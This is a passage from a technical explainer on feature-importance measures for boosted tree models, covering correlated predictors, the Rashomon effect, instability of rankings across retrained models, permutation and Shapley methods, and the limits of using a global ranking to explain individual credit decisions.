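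The reason is how strongly each predictor correlates with the outcome. If every predictor has a variance of 1 and the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is *a*, the covariance of X₁ with the outcome is 1 + *a*. For each of the other three predictors, it is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The other three therefore correlate more strongly with the outcome than X₁ does whenever *a* is below 0.6.

| Correlation between X₁ and X₂ | Correlation of X₁ or X₂ with the outcome | Correlation of the other three with the outcome |
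|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Each of the three works as a rough average of X₁ and X₂, and a program that can split on only one predictor at a time selects the average over either part. These predictors are informative, unlike the useless ones in the previous section, although Fröhlich and colleagues call them noise. In the second case, the three together could account for 98 percent of the variance of X₁ + X₂.

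Boosting does not prevent this. If each pass again fits a straight line to one predictor, with a small learning rate and enough records to make chance negligible, the first passes all use the three predictors that have no effect. Boosting starts to choose X₁ and X₂ only when the covariance has fallen from 1.6 to 0.3, and by then about 95 percent of the total improvement has been credited to the other three. Later passes gradually correct the model by relying more on X₁ and X₂, but so little error remains that the shares barely change. Real trees would give somewhat different figures, especially trees with several splits.

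The socioeconomic score in the dropout model resembles these predictors because it averages separate measures. Suppose parental education and family income each affect dropping out, and the score has no effect beyond its components. The score could still rank first, because a single split on it captures part of both effects. So its relative influence of 42.7 percent is not evidence that general social position matters more than education or income.

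Fröhlich and colleagues propose correcting the problem while the trees are growing. Before the program evaluates a predictor for a split, it reweights the records so that this predictor is no longer correlated with the others. Records with unusual combinations, such as a high X₁ and a low X₂, count for more. The weights effectively shrink the sample, so the analyst has to limit how strong they are. Stronger weighting improves the importance scores but makes predictions somewhat less accurate. In their simulations, the method improved the scores for random forests and neural networks, but they did not test it on boosting, where each new tree would need weights for every predictor at every split.

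## Is there one right ranking when several models fit equally well?

Models that predict an outcome about equally well can rank the predictors differently. Each ranking may correctly describe its own model, so comparing the models' accuracy does not show which ranking is right for the data. Some statisticians therefore report a range of importance for each predictor instead of one score. A theorem from 2026 describes the unavoidable trade-offs of using any single ranking.

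### The Rashomon effect

Breiman (2001) used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models fit about equally well, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same crime. His main example is a linear regression limited to five of 30 predictors. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many of them usually give an error within 1 percent of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration. No predictor appears in all three, and only x₈ appears in two.

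The same happens with trees. When Breiman removed a random 2 or 3 percent of the training records, he could get quite a different tree with almost the same error on test records. Dropping weak predictors makes this instability worse. If an analyst cuts a model from 15 predictors to four, a slight change in the data may well lead to a different four.

Rudin and colleagues (2024) write in *Position* that several models fit equally well on many real datasets. They see this mostly as an opportunity, because an analyst can pick a simpler or fairer model without losing accuracy.

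### A range instead of a score

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose reporting how much any good model could rely on a predictor. The analyst first chooses a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The good models are those whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference model:

R(ε) = { f : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε }.

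A model's reliance on a predictor is the model's loss after shuffling that predictor's values among the records, divided by its original loss. A reliance of 1 means shuffling makes no difference, and 2 means it doubles the loss. The range runs from the lowest reliance among the good models to the highest. If even the highest is low, the analyst can discard the predictor with little increase in loss. Every good model in the class relies heavily on the predictor if even the lowest is high.

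The earlier example with y = 4A + 2B shows how wide a range can be. Suppose the data contain two identical columns of A. Any model of the form 4(wA₁ + (1 − w)A₂) + 2B fits perfectly, where w is a number from 0 to 1. The table shows how much the average squared error rises when each record gets a randomly drawn value of one predictor. (It uses differences because the original error is zero.)

| Weight w on the first copy | First copy of A | Second copy of A | B |
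|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Each copy of A scores from 0 to 8 depending on the model, while B scores 2 in every model. These ranges correctly show that a good model can omit either copy of A, but not that it must include at least one.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) keeps this information by recording all the predictors' scores together for each good model. It then plots the scores for two predictors at a time. A downward slope, as for the two copies of A, means that one predictor matters more when the other matters less, while an upward slope means that their scores rise and fall together. *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (Ning, Ong and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to Shapley contributions.

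Dong and Rudin use the method to criticise a well-known claim about COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the program's scores, found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race or a proxy for it. Dong and Rudin object that another model might fit the scores equally well without using race. Fisher and colleagues studied a class of models that predict COMPAS scores well, and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors. Their conclusion assumes that at least one of these models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

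Fisher and colleagues show how to compute the range of a variable's importance scores across models that fit about equally well, for linear models and for regressions based on similarity between records. Dong and Rudin cover linear and logistic regression, single trees and an image classifier. Neither method is ready for boosted models. An analyst can refit a boosted model many times and note the lowest and highest scores, but the full range may be wider, because refitting finds only the models that the algorithm tends to produce and may miss other good ones.

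### The impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties that a reader might expect of a ranking:

- It is faithful if it puts one predictor above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
- It is stable if it stays the same whichever model the training produces.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of predictors in order, with no ties.

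By the theorem, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful if two models order some pair of predictors differently. Suppose that income scores above parental education in one model and below it in another. A complete ranking must put one predictor first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models, but a faithful ranking must put education first for the second model. Putting education first leads to the same contradiction with the first model.

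Caraker and colleagues checked this proof by computer. It needs no assumptions about boosting, trees or Shapley contributions, so it applies to relative influence as much as to any other score. The result follows almost directly from its premise, because one fixed order cannot agree with two models that disagree. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they compare the theorem with Kenneth Arrow's much deeper result about voting. The practical question is therefore how often good models disagree.

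Models that fit equally well can certainly rank two predictors in opposite orders if the predictors are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns would leave the statistical pattern of the data unchanged. If a model ranks one of them higher, swapping the two inputs gives a model that is just as accurate but ranks the other higher. Assuming that training is equally likely to produce either order, any fixed order for the pair is wrong for about half of the trained models.

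Correlation between predictors is not enough on its own to make refitted models rank them differently, although the paper's title suggests that it is. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.7, refitted models disagreed about half the time when two predictors had equal effects, but always agreed when the effects differed by 0.2, for example 1.1 and 0.9. How large the difference must be for models to agree at higher correlations is unclear. For a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference of 0.2, one of the paper's tables reports 48 percent disagreement and another reports none.

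### How far does the leading predictor pull ahead?

The paper also estimates how much a boosted model exaggerates the predictor it happens to split on first. This part rests on further axioms. For a model with T trees and two predictors whose correlation is r, the axioms set the numbers of splits at

T / (2 − r²) for the predictor chosen first, and (1 − r²)T / (2 − r²) for the other.

Another axiom makes a predictor's importance proportional to its number of splits. The importance ratio is then the first count divided by the second, or 1 / (1 − r²), which grows without limit as the correlation r approaches 1.

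The argument for the split counts is that once the model has used the first predictor, only the part of the second that the first does not share is still useful, and that part has a variance of 1 − r². But with a learning rate of 0.1, each tree removes only a small part of the shared signal. In the straight-line example in the previous section, the unused predictor even became slightly more useful for the next pass. The computer check confirms that the ratio follows from the axioms, but it does not show that boosting satisfies them.

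Caraker and colleagues compared the formula with XGBoost models of 100 trees, using a learning rate of 1. At high correlations, the measured ratios were much smaller than the formula predicted, so they proposed a corrected formula, 1 / (1 − αr²). For one-split trees, they derived an α of about 2/π, or 0.64, which is the share of a normally distributed predictor's variance that one split in the middle can capture. The table uses 0.60, the value that fitted best.

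| Correlation r | Original formula | Corrected formula | Measured, one-split trees | Measured, trees three levels deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.95 | 1.99 | 1.30 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.18 | 2.16 | 1.32 |

The correction changes both the numbers and the conclusion. With α at 0.60, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5, however strong the correlation. In trees three levels deep, correlation hardly affects the ratio. The tenfold advantage at a correlation of 0.95 therefore follows from the axioms, and nothing like it appeared in the experiments.

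These ratios count splits, not improvements, so they do not measure how large the first-mover effect from Caraker and colleagues' companion paper would be for relative influence.

### How often do refitted models disagree?

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection, to see how common the problem is. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each, changing only the random seed, and ranked the predictors by their average absolute Shapley contributions. They then looked at every pair of predictors with a correlation stronger than 0.5. A dataset counted as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10 percent of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked the two predictors in the less common order.

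By this definition, 52 of the 77 datasets (68 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 56 to 77) were unstable. The rate depends heavily on the number of predictors.

| Number of predictors | Datasets | Unstable | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 | 35 |
| 20 to 99 | 29 | 27 | 93 |
| 100 or more | 14 | 13 | 93 |

A dataset counted toward the 68 percent if it had at least one unstable pair of predictors, even if both were near the bottom of the ranking. Datasets with more predictors have more pairs that could qualify. The paper's introduction presents the figure as the share of datasets in which the most important predictor changes, which the survey did not measure.

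The paper calls 68 percent a conservative lower bound because the survey had little statistical power. If the less common order of a pair has a true probability of 10 percent, it appears in at least three of 20 models only 32 percent of the time. The paper elsewhere gives the power as about 60 percent, which is the figure for a true probability of 15 percent. But chance can also make a fairly stable pair look unstable. If the less common order has a true probability of only 5 percent, it still appears in at least three models 7.5 percent of the time, so a dataset with 20 such pairs would have almost an 80 percent chance of being counted if the pairs were independent. The survey is good evidence that some disagreement is common, but the true share could be higher or lower than 68 percent.

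The paper's main example is a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. According to the introduction, either one could rank higher about half the time when the lender retrains the model. The paper's simulation gives a much lower figure. The simulation had 10,000 artificial applicants and five predictors, four of them driven by a common factor, creditworthiness. Income and the debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99, but their order changed only 8 percent of the time across 25 models. Income and credit score, with a correlation of 0.98, never changed places.

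In real data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, three pairs of predictors had correlations of about 0.5 or more, but none of the pairs had an unstable ranking. For example, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, so the models consistently ranked it higher.

Other importance measures were no more stable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on the breast cancer data, which have 30 predictors and therefore 435 pairs of predictors. The table shows how many pairs had a disagreement rate above 10 percent.

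| Measure | Unstable pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Shapley contributions | 41 |
| Permutation importance | 91 |
| SAGE (approximate version) | 92 |
| Boruta-like score | 94 |

SAGE divides the model's accuracy among the predictors by Shapley's rule, and Boruta compares each predictor with shuffled copies. Of the 180 pairs that were unstable by Shapley contributions, 175 were also unstable by permutation importance. The table probably overstates how much the models themselves differ, because each one had its own split into training and test records. When all the models used the same split, 23 percent of pairs were unstable by Shapley contributions.

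### When is the ranking of one model enough?

A bank that uses one fixed model could reply that none of this matters, since its customers face that model and not those that other random seeds would have produced. Caraker and colleagues accept this point, with limits. A fixed model has a fixed ranking, and the instability appears only when someone retrains the model or compares it with another.

For questions about the model itself, the reply is correct. An engineer may want to know which inputs need the most careful checking before the data go into the model. As the example of the copied columns showed, that depends on which columns this model uses, and an average over 25 other models would hide it. The same is true when an auditor asks whether a particular lender's model uses postcode. Caraker and colleagues describe such an audit as a coin flip when postcode is correlated with a similarly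 important predictor, because two auditors who train the model with different seeds may reach opposite conclusions. But both auditors could be right about the models they examined, so the audit needs to examine the model in use and be repeated after each retraining.

Faithfulness in the theorem is also a weak requirement, since the ranking only has to follow the chosen importance score. A ranking by relative influence is faithful in this sense even if it puts a useless predictor with many categories first. A ranking by split counts may order the same model's predictors differently and be just as faithful to its own score.

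One model's ranking is not enough to support a claim about anything beyond that model. An ecologist might conclude from one model that temperature matters more than rainfall for a species in rivers, but another equally accurate model may reverse the order. The same caution applies to choosing which variables to measure in the next study. It also applies to comparing this year's model with last year's, because a change in the ranking could reflect a real change in what is being modeled or only a different random seed.

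### Reporting ties and group totals

Someone who needs a stable ranking can give up completeness and report a tie where the models disagree. Caraker and colleagues propose a test for this. The analyst trains M models with different seeds and calculates, for each pair of predictors, the difference between their scores in each model. The test statistic is

Z = |average difference| / (s / √M),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If Z is below 1.96, the analyst reports a tie, and otherwise ranks the pair by the average scores. On the breast cancer data, Z was also closely related to the rate of disagreement for scores based on split improvement, so the test should be usable with relative influence.

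Even when a pair passes the test, its order can be unreliable in a single model. With 25 models and a Z of 1.96, the average difference is 0.39 standard deviations. If the differences are roughly normal, about 35 percent of single models would have the opposite order. The test therefore supports the order of the averages, and an analyst whose pair passes should publish those averages.

Whether two features tie also depends on how many models the analyst trains, so a tie after five models may only mean that more are needed. The paper's formula requires about 2.71 · σ²/Δ² models to keep the chance of ranking two features wrongly by their average scores to 5 percent, where Δ is the true difference between their scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. The least stable pair in the breast cancer data, two measures of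 tumour cell size with a correlation of 0.98, requires about 120.

The other option, which Caraker and colleagues suggest, is to report a correlated group's total share of the importance and note that the order within the group is unstable. In the dropout model, socioeconomic status, family income and parental education would appear as one entry with 54.2 percent.

The analyst still has to decide which predictors to group. Caraker and colleagues use a correlation of 0.5 as the cutoff, but this can put two uncorrelated predictors, A and C, in the same group because each has a correlation of 0.6 with a third predictor, B. A larger group also has more chances to be credited for noise. It is therefore safer to define the groups by what the variables measure, before looking at the scores, and to list the members beside each total.

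## Do permutation and Shapley measures avoid these faults?

Permutation importance and Shapley contributions each remove some of the faults of relative influence, but neither settles how to divide credit among correlated predictors. An analyst can calculate permutation importance on new records, so a useless predictor gets no credit for splits that fitted noise in the training data. Shapley contributions do not depend on which predictor a tree split on first. Both measures still describe one fitted model, including any arbitrary choices between correlated predictors made during fitting.

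### Permutation importance

Breiman introduced this measure for random forests in 2001, and it works for any model:

1. Calculate the model's average loss on a set of records.
2. Shuffle one predictor's values among the records and leave everything else as it was.
3. Calculate the loss again with the same model.
4. Repeat the shuffling several times and average the increase in loss.

In symbols, the importance of predictor j is

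VIⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ],

where xᵢ′ is record i with a shuffled value of predictor j.

A permutation score is in the units of the loss. In the earlier example with outcomes of 0, 2, 40 and 42, A and B each had 50 percent of the relative influence when the loss was absolute error. Giving each record a randomly drawn value of A raises the average absolute error by 20, while doing the same for B raises it by 1.

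The measure also handles interactions better. In the four-record example where B raises the outcome when A is 0 and lowers it when A is 1, A had only 4 percent of the relative influence. Replacing A with random values raises the average squared error by 0.52, and doing the same to B raises it by 0.50, so the two predictors get similar scores.

On held-out records, a predictor unrelated to everything else has an expected score of zero, however many categories it has, because its shuffled values are statistically no different from the real ones. This advantage depends on which records the software uses. Breiman used the records left out of each tree, but according to Ridgeway, the gbm software shuffles the entire training set. The device address in the Criteo data would probably still look important in gbm, since the model had memorised which addresses were linked to clicks.

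Masking remains a problem. *A global machine learning framework for classifying national CO2 emission levels* applies permutation importance to an XGBoost model with eight predictors, using countries held out of training. Government effectiveness scored highest, at 0.123, while the rule of law scored close to zero. These two measures of governance probably overlap, and a model without government effectiveness might well rely on the rule of law instead.

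### Shuffling creates impossible records

If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values produces records of pregnant men. Hooker and Mentch argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019; journal version with Zhou, 2021) that such records make permutation importance misleading, because the model has to extrapolate to combinations it never saw in training.

One simulation used 2,000 records with ten predictors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome was a weighted sum of the predictors plus a little noise. The first five predictors had a coefficient of 1, and the ninth had 1.2. When all the predictors were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, linear regression still ranked the predictors correctly, but the forests and networks ranked those two above the other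 three with the same coefficient, and often above the ninth.

A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ is strongly correlated with x₁, so in nearly all records both values are low or both are high. Shuffling x₂ creates records with one low value and one high value. A tree has few or no such records in its training data, so it applies a leaf fitted to records where both values are low or both are high. It may then return a prediction typical of high values for a record whose x₁ is low. When this happens, the prediction changes a lot, and x₂ seems important.

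Hooker and Mentch did not test boosting. Boosted trees with several splits should have the same problem, because their leaves also extend into regions without data. The problem should be smaller with one-split trees, because the model is then a sum of single-variable curves, each fitted to values that occur in the data.

### Conditional shuffling and refitting

One remedy is to shuffle only the part of a predictor that the other predictors cannot predict. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes fitting a second model that predicts the predictor from all the others, shuffling that model's residuals and adding them back to its predictions. A student from a rich family might then get a slightly different family income, but not a poor family's income.

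The new values can still fall outside the range of the data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prevent this by converting each predictor to a normal distribution before shuffling and converting it back afterwards. They tried the method on 506 records of Boston house values, using a linear regression with interaction terms. Ordinary shuffling of ZN, which measures how much land is zoned for large lots, raised the squared error by about 220. Predicting the average value for every house would give a squared error of only 84. Their restricted shuffling raised the model's error by 0.72. The random forest they fitted to the same data was much less affected.

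Conditional shuffling also changes the meaning of the score, which now measures what a predictor adds to the others. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the true scores for Hooker and Mentch's ten predictors. Each of the first two has a true score of 0.167 when the predictors are independent, but only 0.033 when those two have a correlation of 0.9. That is less than the score of the seventh predictor, whose coefficient is only half as large. If the data contain five identical columns of A, all five score zero.

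Refitting the model without the predictor and comparing its error with the original model's avoids artificial records. Hooker and Mentch found that this method ranked the predictors in the same order as conditional shuffling, apart from random variation. They also tried shuffling the predictor before refitting, which keeps the number of predictors the same.

In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high when its values were shuffled without refitting the forest, but low when the forest was refitted. The data also include a "feels like" temperature, which probably took its place. Refitting therefore shows whether an analyst could do without a predictor, but not how much the original model relies on it. It also requires a new model for every predictor, so 14 for the dropout data.

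### Shapley contributions

Shapley contributions divide a single prediction among the predictors. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted it to models like boosted trees, under the name SHAP.

Suppose a model gives a patient a risk score of 80 if the patient has both fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. The four combinations are equally common, so the average score is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, revealing the fever raises the expected score from 20 to 40, and then revealing the cough raises it to 80. In this order, fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40. The other order reverses these amounts. Averaging the two orders gives each symptom 30 points, and together they account for the whole difference between 80 and 20.

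With M predictors, the contribution of predictor j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other predictors, and |S| is the number of predictors in it. The term v(S) is the expected prediction given only the values of the predictors in S, so the last bracket is the change in that expectation when the value of predictor j is added. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the predictors in which exactly those in S come before j.

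Shapley values are the only method of dividing a prediction among predictors that satisfies three properties. The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, a missing predictor gets zero, and a predictor's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. Lundberg and Lee call the last property consistency.

### Relying more on a predictor can lower its score

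Relative influence is not consistent. Lundberg and Lee compare the fever model with a second one that adds 10 points whenever the patient has a cough, so its scores are 0, 0, 10 and 90. The second model clearly relies more on cough. The first tree splits on fever and then on cough, but the second splits on cough and then on fever because cough has become the better first split.

The table gives the scores for one patient with each combination of symptoms. Each tree also has a split that separates two nearly equal values, which counts as a split but improves almost nothing.

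| Measure | Fever, first model | Cough, first model | Fever, second model | Cough, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total improvement | 1,600 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 2,500 |
| Number of splits | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Average Shapley contribution (absolute) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

Cough's total improvement falls from 3,200 to 2,500, and its share from 67 to 44 percent. Even in the first model, where the two symptoms play identical roles, cough gets twice as much credit as fever. Most of the improvement comes from combining the symptoms, and whichever predictor the tree splits on second gets the credit for that part.

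Boosting does not correct this fault. If every tree fits the residuals exactly and the learning rate is 0.1, each tree shrinks every residual by a tenth, so the next tree fits the same pattern on a smaller scale. In the second model, every tree splits on cough first, and cough's share stays at 44 percent however many trees are added. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) concludes that total improvement and split counts are unreliable measures of overall importance. That is fair for models with strong interactions, but the fault does not affect one-split trees because they cannot represent interactions.

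### A fast algorithm for trees

Applying the formula directly requires calculating v(S) for every set of predictors, and the number of sets doubles with each predictor added. Lundberg, Erion and Lee's algorithm, Tree SHAP, avoids this by working through each tree once. At a split on a known predictor, it follows the record's branch. At a split on an unknown predictor, it takes a weighted average of both branches, as in Friedman's shortcut for partial dependence. It does this for all the sets at once by tracking what proportion of the sets of each size reach each leaf.

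The fast method reduces the running time from the order of T·L·2ᴹ to T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree, M the number of predictors and D the greatest depth. The dropout model has 14 predictors and 2,014 trees, each with at most four leaves and three levels. Ignoring constant factors, explaining one student would take about 132 million steps by the direct method and 73,000 by the fast one.

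### From one prediction to a ranking

To rank the predictors, analysts usually average the absolute contributions over many records:

Īⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ |φⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾|.

Without the absolute values, positive and negative contributions would cancel. In the example y = 4A + 2B, every contribution is +2 or −2 for A and +1 or −1 for B, so the shares are 67 and 33 percent. Relative influence is on a squared scale, so it gives 80 and 20 percent for the same effects.

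The average has the same weakness as relative influence for rare conditions. A condition that affects 5 of 100 people scores 19 percent as much as an equally strong one that affects half of them. But the individual contributions are still available, and they are large for the five people. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, used them to find rare but serious risk factors for death in a boosted model of 14,407 people. (Whether such contributions can serve as reasons for a decision about one person is the subject of the next section.)

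The Shapley formula uses the model's predictions but not the outcome. A split on a chance pattern changes those predictions, so the predictor gets credit even when the analyst calculates the contributions on held-out records. Shapley contributions therefore still favor useless predictors with many categories. Permutation importance on held-out records and the unbiased split improvement remove this bias, as does SAGE, which divides up the model's accuracy rather than its predictions.

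### What does the model know about the missing values?

The Shapley formula uses the expected prediction when some feature values are unknown, and there are two main ways to calculate it. The interventional version fills in the unknown values from randomly chosen records. The conditional version uses only records that match the known values.

In the earlier example with 400 records, the model predicts 4A + 2B and does not use C, which equals A in 95 percent of the records. For a record where A and C are both 1, the interventional version gives A a contribution of 2 and C a contribution of 0. The conditional version gives A 1.1 and C 0.9, because knowing C already makes A likely to be 1. The conditional result would mislead a reader who wants to know whether the model uses C.

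By default, Lundberg and colleagues' software uses the branch weights described above. The paper calls the results conditional expectations, but a predictor that no tree splits on always gets a score of zero, so the default leaves C masked. Another option treats the predictors as independent, as the interventional version does.

The interventional version of Shapley values creates impossible records, just as ordinary shuffling does. Borgonovo and colleagues found an extreme case in their linear model of Boston house values. The predicted value of house 63 was 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), but the contribution of the property tax rate was 448. One of the predictions used to calculate that contribution was about −1,000. Boosted trees are unlikely to make such extreme predictions, because each tree can return only one of its leaf values.

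Shapley contributions also depend on which model the analyst trained. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that gave equivalent predictions, across 20 datasets. The two models had different sets of top three predictors in 76.8 percent of the pairs, and had none of the three in common in 8 percent. When one model was based on trees and the other was linear, the top three differed in 87.6 percent of pairs. Repeating Tree SHAP ten times on the same model gave identical results, so the disagreement came from the models.

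Two boosted models can also differ, though the amount varies between datasets. In *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings*, the Shapley rankings from XGBoost and LightGBM had a correlation of 0.86, and the same three predictors came top in both, but in a different order. In *Association of NT-proBNP/LVEF with angiographic coronary disease burden in acute myocardial infarction*, XGBoost and CatBoost had a correlation of 0.978. The instability that Caraker and colleagues found when they retrained models on the breast cancer data also occurs with LightGBM and CatBoost. Of 435 pairs of predictors, 162 were unstable with XGBoost, 183 with LightGBM and 160 with CatBoost. Averaging over independently trained models reduces this instability.

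### Scoring groups of predictors

*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) notes that the Shapley contributions of two correlated predictors sometimes have opposite signs. Adding the predictors' separate importance scores would then exaggerate their combined effect.

Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, propose a score that allows for such cancelling. An additive model is a sum of separate curves fⱼ, one for each predictor, sometimes with extra terms for pairs. The score for a group G is

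I_G = (1/n) Σᵢ | Σⱼ fⱼ(xᵢⱼ) |,

where the inner sum runs over the predictors in the group. The program adds the group's contributions within each record before it takes the absolute value. If the predictors push in the same direction, their contributions accumulate, and if they push in opposite directions, they cancel. The analyst can define the groups after fitting the model and does not need to refit it.

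Bosschieter and colleagues used a form of boosting that adjusts each predictor's curve in turn and divides shared information evenly. One of their models predicts symptoms of depression in 521 young people over 1,396 visits. Emotional stability was the most important single predictor, but five of the nine groups of predictors scored higher. The group covering stressful life events and trauma scored highest, although only five of its members were among the top 20 predictors.

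A second model predicts death within 90 days of a hip replacement, using data on 105,336 patients in Pennsylvania. Characteristics of the patient's neighbourhood, such as income and education levels, had as a group about eight times the importance of race, and more importance than age and sex combined. This compares many predictors with one or two, so it does not show that any single neighbourhood characteristic matters more than age.

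The choice of measure affects group rankings too. In the depression data, the group of neuropsychological tests ranked third by this score, fifth when the researchers shuffled whole groups, and seventh in an earlier study. All three methods put life events and personality in the top two places.

The formula applies directly to boosted one-split trees, which are also sums of curves. For larger trees, an analyst could do the same with Shapley contributions. The contributions of five copies of A would add up to +2 or −2 in every record, however the model divided its splits among them.

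### Reweighting the records

The program by Fröhlich and colleagues, as described earlier, reweights the records before it evaluates a predictor for a split. The weight is

w = P(xⱼ) / P(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ),

which is how common the predictor's value is overall, divided by how common it is among records with the same values of the other predictors.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are each 0 or 1 and agree in 80 of 100 records, and the outcome equals X₁. The average outcome is 0.8 when X₂ is 1 and 0.2 when it is 0, although X₂ has no effect. The program gives the 80 matching records a weight of 0.625 and the other 20 a weight of 2.5. The four combinations of X₁ and X₂ then count equally, and the difference between the averages disappears.

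The method can also reveal the effect of a predictor that looks useless. In another of their examples, X₂ lowers the outcome by 3, but it usually occurs together with X₁, which raises it by 5. The two effects cancel exactly, so the average outcome is the same with and without X₂, and an ordinary first split on X₂ would bring no improvement. After the reweighting, the averages differ by 3.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². In the first example, the 100 weighted records have an effective sample size of only 64. If X₁ and X₂ agreed in 95 percent of the records, it would be 19. The program therefore keeps the effective sample size above a chosen minimum.

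Fröhlich and colleagues ran 200 simulations at each minimum, with ten predictors, two of which affected the outcome. Lower minimums made the random forests' scores much better at identifying the two real predictors, with a small loss of accuracy. When the correlations changed between the training and test records, the reweighted forests often predicted better than ordinary ones.

### How far do the measures disagree?

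Measures based on similar ideas usually agree fairly well on the same model. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) divides a model's predictions into parts due to single predictors and parts due to combinations of predictors. Its rankings had average correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 with those from three Shapley-based methods, including Tree SHAP. But all of these methods measure changes in the prediction, so the correlations are little evidence that they agree with measures of accuracy.

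Permutation and Shapley rankings can differ widely. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports that high blood pressure ranked first of 12 predictors by Shapley contributions and last by permutation importance. The study attributes the difference to interactions with other conditions, such as high cholesterol. Interactions alone are not a convincing explanation, because shuffling a predictor disrupts its interactions too. Another possibility is that blood pressure changed the predictions a lot without making them more accurate.

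*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) tested several explanation methods on decision trees, using artificial data for which the true importance was known. No method was clearly best, and none matched the true importance on average across the datasets.

Some disagreement is inevitable because the measures quantify different things. The table shows six of them for the example with 400 records, where the model predicts 4A + 2B and C is a close copy of A.

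| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative influence (%) | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional shuffling | 1.52 | 2 | 0 |
| Increase in error after refitting | 0.76 | 1 | 0 |
| Average Shapley contribution, interventional | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average Shapley contribution, conditional | 1.19 | 1 | 0.90 |

Permutation importance and interventional Shapley contributions are suited to checking what this model relies on, and both put A first. Permutation importance on held-out records also shows whether that reliance makes the predictions more accurate. Refitting the model without each predictor in turn is better suited to deciding which one to stop collecting. Losing B reduces accuracy more than losing A, because C can stand in for A. Conditional shuffling gives the same order without refitting. Only conditional Shapley contributions show that C carries information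 about the outcome, and they do so by giving it credit even though the model never uses it.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) recommends conditional shuffling or refitting to find out whether a predictor is related to the outcome once the others are known, but says it is unclear which works better in practice. For the dropout data, a researcher could delete parental education and refit the model to see whether it adds anything to the socioeconomic score. To find out how much these two predictors and family income contribute together, the researcher would have to delete all three at once.

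## Can a ranking explain a decision about one person?

A ranking by relative influence is the same for everyone the model scores, so it cannot show which of a person's input values raised or lowered their score. Even an accurate account of one person's score may give a poor reason for the decision, as the welfare fraud models of the Dutch cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam illustrate.

### The wrong reason for a refusal

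Suppose a lender scores applicants with the earlier formula, 4A + 2B, and refuses anyone who scores below 5. A might be 1 for people with a steady job, and B 1 for people who have lived at the same address for a year. A has 80 percent of the relative influence and B has 20 percent. The table shows how each value moves the score from the average of 3.

| Applicant | A | B | Score | Effect of A | Effect of B | Decision |
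|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 6 | +2 | +1 | Accept |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 4 | +2 | −1 | Refuse |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | +1 | Refuse |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | Refuse |

The second applicant has a steady job but moved recently. The job (A) raised the score by 2 and the move (B) lowered it by 1, so the only adverse factor is B, which has a 20 percent share of the relative influence. If the lender gave the top-ranked predictor as its reason, it would cite the job, the only factor in this applicant's favor. The same reason would be correct for the third applicant, but only by coincidence.

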